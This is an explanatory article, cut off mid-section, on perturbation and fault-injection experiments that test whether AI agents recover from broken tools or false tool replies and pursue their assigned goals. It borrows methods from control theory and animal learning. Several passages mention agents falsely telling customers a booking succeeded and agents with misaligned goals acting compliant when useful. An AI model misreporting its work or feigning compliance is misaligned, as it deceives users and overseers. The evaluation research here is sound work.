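# Fault-injection and perturbation experiments for measuring goal-directedness of AI agents

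## What a perturbation experiment on an AI agent is

A perturbation experiment is a test in which a researcher deliberately disturbs an AI agent partway through a task and records what it does next. The researcher may break one of the agent's tools, change its surroundings, give it false information or alter its own output. When the disturbance imitates a malfunction, such as a timeout or a wrong returned value, engineers call it a fault and the method fault injection. If the agent returns to the task, it is hard to tell how much this shows about the agent, and whether it shows something about its reliability or its goals.

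### The agent and its loop

In this literature, an agent is a language model (or some other decision rule) that acts in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Most actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a calculator, a search engine or a reservation system. In Iannillo's *ChaosLLM*, a fault-injection framework for such agents, the model picks a tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, runs the tool and returns the output to the model as an observation. The loop ends when the model judges that it has enough information to answer the request. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together.

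Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a reservation from a Tuesday flight to a Thursday flight. The agent looks up the reservation, searches for Thursday seats, calls the tool that changes the reservation, and tells the customer it has made the change.

Researchers have built simulated airline desks much like this one. In *τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark, a program plays the customer. The agent can read the company's policy and call tools, but it can reach the database only through those tools. In the benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent's instructions allow it to message the customer or call a tool on each turn, but not both.

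The environment state is the actual condition of the environment, which here means the contents of the airline's database. An observation is any information the agent receives, through a tool's reply or a message from the customer. The trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations in one run. What the trajectory reports can differ from the state. For example, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no such reservation. Anthropic counts the database as the outcome in that case. *τ-bench* computes its score from the final database and the agent's messages to the customer.

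The reservation tool can fail halfway if the connection drops after the agent sends the change but before it receives a reply. The agent then cannot tell whether the database holds the new flight or the old one. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes the agent's options. Trying again may apply the change twice, assuming success may hide a change that never happened, and stopping leaves it unclear which flight is booked.

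In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a version that is harder to detect, using the airline desk from *τ-bench*. They blocked the change to the reservation but let the tool report success. The agent could discover that the customer is still flying on Tuesday only by checking the reservation again.

### Why an undisturbed success says little

Suppose the agent moves the flight to Thursday and nothing breaks. A short script could have done the same by looking up the reservation, taking the first Thursday seat, calling the reservation tool, and printing a message that the flight has moved. None of these steps depends on whether the flight actually moved. But when nothing breaks, the script can produce the same sequence of actions as an agent that chooses its actions based on the outcome.

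A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible history of actions and observations. Two policies can agree on every history that ordinary runs produce and disagree on all others. Any statistic computed from ordinary runs then has the same expected value for both policies, so collecting more of these runs doesn't help tell them apart.

William James made this point about living things in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings move toward a magnet and Romeo moves toward Juliet, both in a straight line if nothing is in the way. The difference between them shows only when something blocks them. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it. "With the filings the path is fixed", James wrote, whereas with the lover the end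 is fixed.

In the airline example, the obstacle is a connection that drops while the agent is changing a reservation. A fixed script moves on to its next line and tells the customer that the change went through. An agent that steers by the outcome has a reason to recheck the reservation, and then to retry the change, look for another way to make it, or admit that it could not.

Programmers often write lines such as "on timeout, try again up to three times", and a script with that line may well recover from the dropped connection without being guided by a goal. One successful recovery therefore rules out only scripts that made no provision for that fault. This concern also applies to language models, because their training text presumably contains many examples of retries.

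Ordinary benchmarks rarely perturb the agent's environment. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which studies failures under the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), observes that current benchmarks assume tools respond correctly and on time. A high score on such a benchmark therefore comes from many undisturbed runs.

### The experiment in four steps

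1. The researcher runs the agent on the task with nothing broken, several times over. These are the clean runs.
2. In fresh runs of the same task, the researcher introduces a disruption at a chosen point. In the flight example, the connection drops when the agent calls the reservation tool.
3. The researcher lets the agent carry on, and records both the trajectory and the final state of the environment.
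4. The researcher compares the disrupted runs with the clean ones and counts how often the agent got back to its objective, under a stated rule for what counts.

Iannillo's experiment is a small but complete example. It combined five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill and converting euros to dollars, with five kinds of fault and three models. It ran each combination three times, for 225 faulty runs, and also ran the same prompts without faults. A faulty run counted as correct if its answer matched the fault-free one in meaning, and a person checked the final labels.

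Experimenters need to repeat the clean runs because a model's output varies from run to run, so a success in one clean run and a failure in one disrupted run could easily be due to luck. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed).

Suppose the airline agent moves the flight in 18 of 20 clean runs and in 11 of 20 disrupted ones. If the fault reached the agent in all 20 disrupted runs, the agent's return rate is 55%. Many papers call this figure "recovery". The agent also failed in two clean runs, so a couple of the nine failures in the disrupted runs would probably have happened without the fault.

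Step three requires the trajectory as well as the outcome, and a pair of runs that He and colleagues use as an illustration shows why. In both runs, the reservation tool falsely reports success and the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. In one, the agent reads the unchanged reservation only after telling the customer. In the other, it already had the unchanged reservation in its context. A score based on the final message treats the two runs alike, although only the second agent had evidence against its claim when it made it.

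### Assigned goals and underlying goals

The assigned goal is the objective in the agent's instructions, such as getting a customer onto the Thursday flight. The underlying goal is the outcome, if there is one, that organises the agent's behaviour. The two may coincide, but the agent might instead be working towards a message the customer will accept, a quick end to the conversation, or a good mark from whatever grades the run. A smooth run fits all of these goals equally well, because they are all met when the tool works.

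A false report of success from a tool can help show whether an agent is pursuing what its instructions asked for, provided the agent checks the result. An agent that reads the reservation, sees that it is still for Tuesday, and tells the customer that everything is done is not behaving as though the reservation mattered to it. An agent that never checks is harder to judge, because it may be pursuing what the instructions asked for and simply believe the tool.

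Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. They distrust behaviour on its own because consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, and because an agent with misaligned goals may behave as instructed when doing so is useful to it.

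Arghal and colleagues' own experiment includes a mild case of something other than the assigned goal influencing an agent. They told a language model to walk to a goal square on a grid, and in one variant they left a key on the grid with no door for it to open. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it also picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction. This behavior is far from a hidden agenda, but the success rate alone would barely have revealed it.

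Even the assigned goal can be ambiguous, and whoever writes the scoring rule decides which version counts. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, on a flight-booking problem from *τ²-Bench*, found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

### What researchers mean by "goal-directed"

Philosophers of biology usually identify goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity. Persistence is returning to a path towards a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching that goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. It resumes its course after a passing pod of whales has drawn it away, and it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

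A second definition of goal-directedness is based on effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". An agent can fail at a task and still score high on this measure if it did all it could.

On the third reading, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way and gives the example of a mouse that goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

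These readings can give different results for the same run. Suppose the airline agent's reservation tool is permanently down and no other tool can change a flight. The agent tries everything it has, then tells the customer that it can't make the change. Because it never gets back to a path towards the Thursday flight, it scores poorly on a count of returns, but by the effort standard it may be fully goal-directed.

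### Two lines of work

Engineers and students of goals have both come to this kind of experiment, for different reasons.

Engineers use these experiments to find out whether a product keeps working when its parts fail. Iannillo places the method in the tradition of software fault injection and of chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately disrupting live services to see whether they degrade gracefully. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a recovery comes from the model or from the software around it, called the harness. Xu collected 96 model responses in advance and replayed them through different versions of the harness, so no model was running during the fault trials. The full version recovered in 300 of 300 cases, and a version without the action log and some related safeguards recovered in 200 of 300. Because the model's output was identical in both, the difference was due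 entirely to the harness.

Most fault-injection studies of agents belong to this line of work. Their return rates measure reliability, and readers who take them as evidence about goals are making their own inference.

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, ask instead whether an agent's behaviour is organised around a goal, and if so, which one. Everitt and colleagues say this matters for safety because excessive goal-directedness is a precondition for an AI system using unsafe or unethical means to a long-term end. One of their tests is a perturbation experiment designed to measure goal-directedness. They ask a model to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower falls down once it reaches a certain height. The model can then start again or give up.

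The philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their reasons is that goals have no fixed level of generality. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The airline agent that works around a broken tool might likewise be trying to book a particular seat on Thursday, book any flight that gets the customer there in time, or stop the customer complaining. Dropping a single connection will seldom show which of these goals it has.

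## Disturbance tests from control theory, biology and animal learning

Researchers were disturbing thermostats, bacteria and rats and observing how they responded long before language model agents existed. As with the airline agent, they found that a system can recover from a disturbance while leaving it unclear what it returned to. Their methods do more than count recoveries, and for some animals they lead to the opposite conclusion from a count.

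### The Test for the Controlled Variable

William Powers applied control engineering to psychology. He held that much behaviour works like a thermostat: the organism perceives some quantity, called the controlled variable, compares it with a preferred value and acts to reduce the difference. Anything that pushes the variable away from that value is a disturbance, and the organism's actions cancel it. An observer can see the actions but has to infer the controlled variable.

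Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, describes a procedure for doing so, the Test for the Controlled Variable. In outline:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Choose a disturbance that ought to change that variable, and work out what value it would take if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the variable.
4. If the variable moved about as far as predicted, drop the guess. If it barely moved, keep the guess and try another disturbance.

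Marken's example is a beaver building a dam. One guess is that the beaver controls the noise of running water and aims to hear none. To test this, an experimenter could play the sound of water through a loudspeaker near the dam. The guess is wrong if the noise at the beaver's ears rises and stays high, but remains possible if the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise is gone. Marken says nobody has run the full test on beavers, though observations suggest they may control water noise along with other things.

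The test fails without the prediction in step two, which is easy to skip. For example, a boulder stays put when somebody leans on it, but anyone who knows its weight would predict that, so the result is no sign of control.

Marken mentions in a footnote that a device controlling humidity can pass for one controlling temperature. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a room is at 20 °C and 40% relative humidity, and an unfamiliar device runs the furnace. An experimenter guesses that the device controls temperature and switches on an electric heater. If the furnace stayed at a fixed setting, the heater would warm the room to 26 °C. Instead, the device turns the furnace down and the room stays at 20 °C, so the device seems clearly to control temperature.

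Relative humidity falls as air warms, though. Unopposed, the heater would have lowered humidity from 40% to about 28%, so a device that held humidity at 40% would also have turned the furnace down. To tell whether the device controls temperature or humidity, the experimenter needs a disturbance that changes only one of them, such as a humidifier.

| Disturbance | If nothing resists | If the device controls temperature | If the device controls humidity |
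|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heater | 26 °C, 28% | 20 °C, 40% | 20 °C, 40% |
| Humidifier | 20 °C, 55% | 20 °C, 55% | 25 °C, 40% |

When the humidifier is on, a temperature controller makes no correction, so the humidity rises. A humidity controller turns up the furnace until the warmer air brings relative humidity back to 40%, at about 25 °C.

Marken's test compares the result with what would have happened if the system had not reacted at all, whereas the flight example uses a clean run as the baseline. If the dropped connection restores itself and the harness resends the request, the customer gets the Thursday flight whatever the model does, but this would be counted in the return rate as the model's recovery. A third set of runs, with the fault in place and the model idle, would detect such cases.

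Marken also warns against reading too much into how strongly a system reacts. The force a cyclist needs on the brakes to stop for a pedestrian depends on how wet the road is, so a cyclist may seem to have become more responsive when only the road has changed. Similarly, an agent that makes nine tool calls after one fault and two after another may be equally persistent in both cases, because the first fault may take more calls to repair.

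### Why watching is not enough

A well-controlled variable shows little sign of the actions that control it. Marken describes a task in which Powers had people move a handle to hold a cursor on a target while an invisible disturbance pushed the cursor about. People could judge which way to move only by watching the cursor, yet its position had almost no correlation with their handle movements. The disturbance correlated with those movements at about −0.99. An observer who tried to identify the controlled variable by its correlation with behaviour would have picked the disturbance instead of the cursor's position.

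In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) turned another of Powers's demonstrations into an experiment. Two people each hook a pen through one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands and move the pens over a whiteboard. One moves freely, while the other has been secretly told to keep the knot over a dot and so has to mirror every movement of the first. The researchers showed a video of this to 102 people at university open days and asked what the second person had been told to do. Nobody got it right. Many looked at the line the pen had left and thought the person was trying to draw something, in one case two boxing kangaroos.

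Of 203 people who took the test online and had not seen it before, 13% answered correctly. In a third study, the researchers told some viewers to watch the knot and others to watch the pen. The instruction made no difference, with five of 40 correct in the first group and four of 39 in the second. These viewers could see the disturbance the whole time, but they had no guess about the knot and no prediction of where it would have gone if the second person had held still. Someone reading an agent's trajectory after a fault is in much the same position, with a long record of actions and no list of candidate goals to check it against.

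Marken (2017) asks visitors to the web demonstration *Just Following Instructions* to keep a salmon-coloured disk at about a quarter of an inch across. The computer keeps changing the disk's size, and the visitor cancels the changes with the mouse. Six grey disks surround the target. They stay the same size in the first phase and grow and shrink in the second.

In the sample results on the page, the visitor controlled the target nearly three times as accurately in the first phase as in the second. The visitor's errors in the second phase followed the grey disks, with the target growing when they grew and shrinking when they shrank. Marken concludes that the visitor was controlling the relationship between the target and its surroundings all along. While the grey disks stayed constant, keeping that relationship steady also kept the target's size steady, so the two guesses predicted the same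 behaviour.

The error scores alone would suggest that performance collapsed in the second phase. On Marken's account, the visitor kept controlling the same variable just as well, but it was never quite the one in the instructions. Alternatively, the visitor may have wanted the right size and misjudged it because of the surroundings. In Powers's theory, these descriptions are equivalent because people always control perceptions. But they describe different goals, since a visitor who wanted the right size and misjudged it would presumably accept a ruler. The demonstration can't distinguish between them because it doesn't offer one.

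### Persistence and plasticity as numbers

With Marken's test, an experimenter keeps or rejects one guess at a time. Lee and McShea wanted to measure goal-directedness on a scale, so they quantified persistence and plasticity, two concepts they took from the twentieth-century philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel.

Persistence is the share of moves that bring the system nearer its goal, corrected for luck:

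P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that reduce the distance to the goal, and R is the chance that a random move would reduce it. A system that always moves closer scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. R is 0.5 on an open line but differs near a wall, because the wall rules out some moves. Where every possible move leads towards the goal, R is 1 and the measure is undefined, which is reasonable because no move there could be evidence of goal-directedness.

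Plasticity measures how the length of the path to the goal changes with the starting distance. It is defined as Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of a line fitted to path length against starting distance. A system that heads straight for its goal travels one extra unit for every extra unit of starting distance, so its slope and plasticity are both 1. A slope of 4 gives a plasticity of 0.25.

They tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a narrow channel towards a higher concentration of an attractive chemical. They tracked the bacteria with a camera and scored every half-second of movement as towards or away from the chemical. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) were towards the chemical, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Most other stretches came out near 0.04. A bacterium's bias towards the chemical is barely visible in any one move, but it shows up over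 this many moves. Plasticity was 0.714 with the finish line at one point in the channel and 0.502 with the line further up.

The second subject was a person who searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by running one finger over a grid marked on the plate. The person did this 40 times, with the source in a different place each time. When the finger was between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves brought it closer. Given the grid and its edges, a random move had a 37.9% chance of doing so, and persistence was therefore (0.654 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379), or 0.44. Persistence stayed between 0.39 and 0.48 out to four units, about as far as the person could feel the heat, and was between 0.09 and 0.26 from four to twelve units. Plasticity was only 0.176.

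On these figures the person was far more persistent than the bacteria and far less plastic. Lee and McShea put little weight on the comparison because the two set-ups have so little in common, but they conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The person's low plasticity probably reflects the short range at which a fingertip can feel heat as much as it reflects the pursuit of heat, since most of a long path was spent searching before there was anything to feel. Persistence was above zero even during this search, which Lee and McShea attribute mainly to the person steering away from the edges to cover new ground. A positive score can therefore come from sensible exploring as well as from homing in on the heat.

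Neither experiment imposed a disturbance, which is odd because the measure's definition begins with one. Lee and McShea argue that the kind of disturbance does not matter, so persistence amounts to a tendency to move towards the goal from wherever the system is. That works if a system's behaviour at a given position does not depend on how it got there, which may be close enough to true for a bacterium. It is not true for an agent built on a language model, because its input includes the record of the run. For example, after an airline agent's reservation call fails, its input contains an error message that was not there before the call, although the database looks the same in both cases.

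Lee and McShea state that their numbers stop being meaningful if the surroundings or the system change dramatically partway through a run. A fault changes an agent's surroundings mid-run, so the formula would need separate figures for the moves before and after the fault.

Their plasticity figure for bacteria includes only those that reached the finish line within the recording. The researchers doubt that this biased the slope much, and they may be right about bacteria. But in tests of disrupted agents, leaving out the runs that never got back would remove the failures the experiment was meant to detect.

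### Flint's optimizing system

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed a related idea in the essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by improving an estimate step by step. Suppose the estimate has reached 1.39 and somebody overwrites it with 1.8. A well-behaved program still ends at 1.414, so both numbers lie in the basin. If somebody overwrites the estimate with −1, the program may settle at the negative root, −1.414. The target set here contains only the positive root, so −1 lies outside the basin. Overwriting the program's own instructions could stop it from making any progress.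 A system is robust only to a particular range of perturbations, so a claim that it "recovers" is incomplete without that range.

Plasticity in Nagel's sense corresponds roughly to the width of the basin, and persistence to how the system responds to a disturbance inside it. But Flint's definition is broader than Nagel's, since it counts a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system. Nagel added a requirement to exclude cases like a marble in a bowl, which Okasha (2022) calls "somewhat obscure" in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Okasha thinks such attempts have failed, and argues that what a process actually does leaves its goal heavily underdetermined.

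Flint also applies the definition to a whole system without first dividing it into an agent and the thing the agent works on. The airline's model, harness and database would together form one system with Thursday reservations as its target set. That suits an engineer, and it fits Xu's replayed responses, where changes to the harness alone determined whether recovery was full or partial. But it doesn't identify what the model inside the system is pursuing.

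### Making the outcome worthless

The tests described so far look for a goal by checking whether a system keeps coming back after a disturbance, whereas psychologists who study animal learning check whether the animal stops what it was doing.

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing, with no thought of food. The rat presses at the same rate in either case. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) distinguishes the two cases by making the food unappealing to the rat.

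The two researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the control rats an aversion to the other food. To create such an aversion, the experimenter lets the rat eat the food and then injects the rat with lithium chloride to make it ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recall in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. When all the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

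The control rats had an aversion too, and Adams and Dickinson checked that it was about as strong, so general queasiness can't explain the difference. Because the lever delivered nothing during the test, the rats couldn't learn by pressing it that it now produced disgusting food. A rat that pressed less must therefore have combined two things it had learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now bad.

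Overtraining can remove the effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that rats with moderate training press less after devaluation, while rats with much longer training keep pressing. Psychologists call it a habit when the animal keeps pressing even though it would refuse the food if offered.

A test of whether behavior resumes after an interruption would miss this. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which a lever slid into the box, the rat's fifth press earned a pellet, and the lever slid out again. Each reward was followed by an interruption, and the rats learned to start pressing again whenever the lever came back. After extended training, they pressed even when the pellet had become something they would not eat. The lever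 prompted them to resume, and the food no longer influenced whether they did. The airline script with a built-in retry would likewise recover from the dropped connection just as readily if the customer no longer needed the flight.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. After the same early training, some mice had two days on the final reward schedule and the others had seven. To devalue the drink, they let each mouse have as much as it wanted of the flavour it had been trained with for 45 minutes, then counted its lever presses during ten minutes without reward. On another day they did the same with a different flavour, to control for the effect of a full stomach. They divided the presses on the devalued day by the total for both days. A mouse that presses 20 times on the devalued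 day and 80 times on the other scores 0.2, and one unaffected by the devaluation scores 0.5. The mice with two days on the final schedule pressed significantly less on the devalued day, while those with seven showed no difference.

Manusky and colleagues then reversed the rule. The drink came every 20 seconds without a press, and any press restarted the clock. The overtrained mice kept pressing and so got fewer drinks. This second test changes the effect of pressing but not the value of the drink. Okasha reports that Dickinson later required sensitivity to both before calling an action goal-directed. Okasha objects that requiring sensitivity to the action's effect is too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn new causal rules.

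Overtraining doesn't produce habits after a fixed amount of training. Bouton describes rats whose behavior was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures had produced habits after about 360. Those rats could earn food only while a tone sounded, and about half the tones ended without any food. When every tone brought food, habits formed. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. Habitual behavior can also become goal-directed again. When Manusky and colleagues chemically inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, in overtrained mice, the mice went back to pressing less for a drink they had already had their fill of.

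### When carrying on is not a habit

Factors other than habit may keep an animal working for a devalued outcome, and researchers have taken some time to distinguish them.

The simplest reason a goal-directed action can look like a habit is that the reward's new value has not yet influenced the action. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in one order or the other, to get sugar water. They made half the rats ill straight after drinking it, and the other half six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the drink. In a test the next day, the rats with the immediate illness performed the second action, the one next to the reward, less than the other rats did, but the two groups did not differ on the first. In a follow-up experiment, all the rats became ill straight away, and some then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those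 rats performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only plain water. They apparently had to find out that they now disliked the drink before the dislike could affect the first action. An experimenter who measured only that action, without letting the rats taste the drink again, would have concluded that it was a habit.

Undertrained animals can give the same result in a devaluation test as overtrained ones. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two and eight sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. The early insensitivity can hardly be an ingrained habit after so little training. The rats' behavior also differed in other ways between the two insensitive stages. For example, they reliably distinguished their own lever from an unfamiliar one late in training but not early on.

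The evidence from people is even less clear. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. Other researchers used snacks as rewards and found that many participants kept pressing for food they had just eaten their fill of, even after a single day of training. They took this as a sign that habits form fast.

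Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of those people still wanted the snack, perhaps for later. They replaced the food with pictures of gold and diamonds worth money, trained 107 students for either one or three days, and then announced that one of the two would now cost them money. Both groups pressed much less for that outcome, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between them. The 36 students who adjusted least also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some of them had missed or misread the announcement. A devaluation test therefore needs a separate check that the outcome lost its value for each subject.

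### What the experimenter has to supply

To run Marken's test, the experimenter must first propose a variable that the agent might be controlling. For the airline agent, the obvious candidate is the flight in the database, but it could also be the customer's satisfaction or whether the conversation has finished. The experimenter then needs a way to disturb each candidate without affecting the others, as the humidifier did. Experiments that pit rival goals against each other in AI agents need this too. Experimenters can only test the candidates they think of, and the rubber-band viewers show how easily people miss one.

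Lee and McShea's measures need a known goal and a distance to it. On a metal plate, a ruler can measure that distance. For a reservation, one could count the tool calls left on the shortest route to a Thursday seat, so that finding the booking reduces the distance by one. The correction for chance is harder to apply to tool calls. A random mover on a grid often steps toward the goal, but a random tool call with random text would almost never help. R would then be close to zero, and persistence would be roughly the share of calls that are useful. Flint's definition doesn't need a distance, but someone still has to specify which final states belong to the target set and which perturbations count.

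A devaluation test has to change the value of an outcome while leaving the route to it intact. Experimenters can do this to a rat by making it ill, but not to a language model. The nearest equivalent is to add information partway through the run, such as a note in the customer's file that the Thursday meeting is off. An agent that reads the note and books the flight anyway resembles the overtrained rat, while one that books it without opening the file is closer to the students who missed the announcement about the gold. Telling these cases apart requires checking the trajectory to see whether the agent read the note.

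## How a disruption is placed in an agent's run

Experimenters usually disturb an agent by putting a small program between the model and its tools. One such program is MCP-Injector, from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. For each tool call, it reads the tool's name and inputs, checks whether a fault is due, passes the call on or blocks it, alters the reply if necessary, and writes a log entry. This method requires no changes to the agent or the tools.

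The experimenter still has to decide where the fault enters, what the agent sees of it, when it starts and how long it lasts. These decisions determine what the agent must do to resume the task. If a dropped connection works again on the next call, the agent only has to retry, but if a tool is permanently unavailable, the agent has to find another way to do the task.

### Where a fault can enter

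| Place | A disruption in the flight example | A way back |
|---|---|---|
| Error channel | The reservation tool answers "gateway timeout" | Reread the reservation, then try again if needed |
| List of tools | The tool that changes reservations disappears | Cancel and rebook, or tell the customer it can't be done |
| Returned value | The search shows a full Thursday flight as having seats | Search again, or choose another flight when the booking fails |
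| Stored state | The booking reverts to Tuesday after the agent has changed it | Reread the reservation and change it again |
| Instructions or carried-over context | A summary of the earlier conversation has the wrong reservation number | Ask the customer for the number |
| The model's own output | The injector changes "Thursday" to "Friday" in the agent's request | Read the confirmation and correct the booking |

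The error channel, the part of a tool's reply that indicates a failed call, is the easiest place to start because the injector can send a canned message without changing anything else. If the tool changes something, the experimenter also has to decide whether the change went through before the error. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents on simulated scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. In its published procedure, the injector returns a timeout message without running the tool. A booking that times out was therefore never made, and retrying it is always safe. This leaves out the difficulty in the flight example, where the booking may have gone through before the connection dropped.

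An experimenter can also place a fault in the list of tools that the agent reads before it acts. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, removed tools from this list, added nonexistent ones, and rewrote descriptions, in one case so that a file reader seemed to open only certain file types. With Tencent's model Hunyuan-3-High, false descriptions lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by about five. Each group had only 19 cases, and the mix of tasks differed between groups, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: an agent can notice a missing tool and work around it, whereas a false description raises no error.

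When the fault is in the returned value, the call appears to succeed but the reply is wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, shifted a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, and left the stored data as a normal call would have. In the airline test by He and colleagues, the reply was false because the reservation never changed. An agent that checks again can find the error in both tests, but in the airline test it still has to change the flight.

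Experimenters can also change the stored state directly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) used the operating system to make a file unreadable before the run began, so every tool that tried to open it got the same refusal.

Xu and colleagues also edited the user's request, the written procedures for the task, and the context carried over from an earlier conversation. In each of these, and in the tool descriptions, they removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or put in something false, for a total of 12 kinds of perturbation.

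The last place to insert a disruption is the model's own output. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied systems of cooperating language-model agents. Its interceptor catches a model's output before it reaches a tool or another agent. The interceptor may swap the chosen tool for a similar one or alter the inputs. A second language model writes the subtler errors, such as a plan whose steps depend on each other in a circle.

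The effect of this kind of fault depends on what the agent can later read about its own action. Suppose the injector changes "Thursday" to "Friday" in the airline agent's request. If the trajectory still shows a request for Thursday, the agent can see that something went wrong outside its control. If the injector rewrites the trajectory too, the agent appears to have asked for Friday itself, and it has to contradict what looks like its own earlier step to correct the error.

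### What the agent sees, and for how long

An explicit fault comes with an error message, while an implicit fault returns a well-formed result whose content is wrong. Some implicit faults are much harder to detect than others. A negative number of seats is suspicious on its own, but a fare that is 30% too high may look ordinary unless the agent has another source to compare it with. As He and colleagues point out, whether the agent finds such a source can depend on which tools it calls next.

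A transient fault can disappear on retry, while a permanent one stays, but experimenters implement transient faults differently. Kaynar and colleagues gave each retry a 50% chance of success, so a quarter of agents that retry twice will still face the fault by chance. Kraishan's faults fire once, and later calls behave normally. But Kraishan also describes the missing tool as the one fault that no retry can undo, so it is unclear whether that tool comes back.

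In Gupta's procedure, faults that a retry can fix return an error message, and the others return an altered result. If an agent does worse on the second group, the cause could be that the faults last or that they are hard to see. The procedure also makes a new random draw at every call, so an account that is suspended on one call may not be suspended on the next.

The timing of a fault is hard to control. Kraishan aimed for the middle of each task by halving the number of user messages and setting the fault to fire at the first suitable tool call from that step onwards. But agents often make several calls per message, so the median fault came at the third call, whereas the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. Timeouts and false values came at a median of step two, and missing tools and renamed parameters at step five. Comparing timeouts with missing tools therefore also means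 comparing earlier faults with later ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a claim about recovery should state when the fault occurred, and cites measurements by Vogel and colleagues in which the effect of a fault changed over successive failures.

An experiment can inject a fault once or repeatedly. In Gupta's medium setting, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of a fault. Without faults, agents averaged 2.1 calls on scheduling tasks and 5.4 on travel tasks. At those lengths, about a third of scheduling runs and two-thirds of travel runs would include at least one fault, so agents would look less robust on travel tasks even if they handled each fault equally well. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes the same effect in its own design, which also sets the probability per step.

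Random faults are useful for imitating failures in production, but a single fault at a known place is better for finding out what one fault did. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool reply in a clean run, then replays the recording to the same agent with only one reply changed, at a chosen tool and call number. Any call that isn't in the recording goes to the real tool. This works best for tools that only read data. In the flight example, for instance, the clean run would have moved the real reservation, so without a reset the agent in the second run could look up the booking and find the customer already on the Thursday flight.

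### ToolMaze, a worked design

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, thought earlier tests had two weaknesses: they placed faults at random, and they didn't list all the ways to solve a task, so an agent that replanned was hard to tell from one that got lucky. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, settles both matters before any agent runs. They build each task in three steps:

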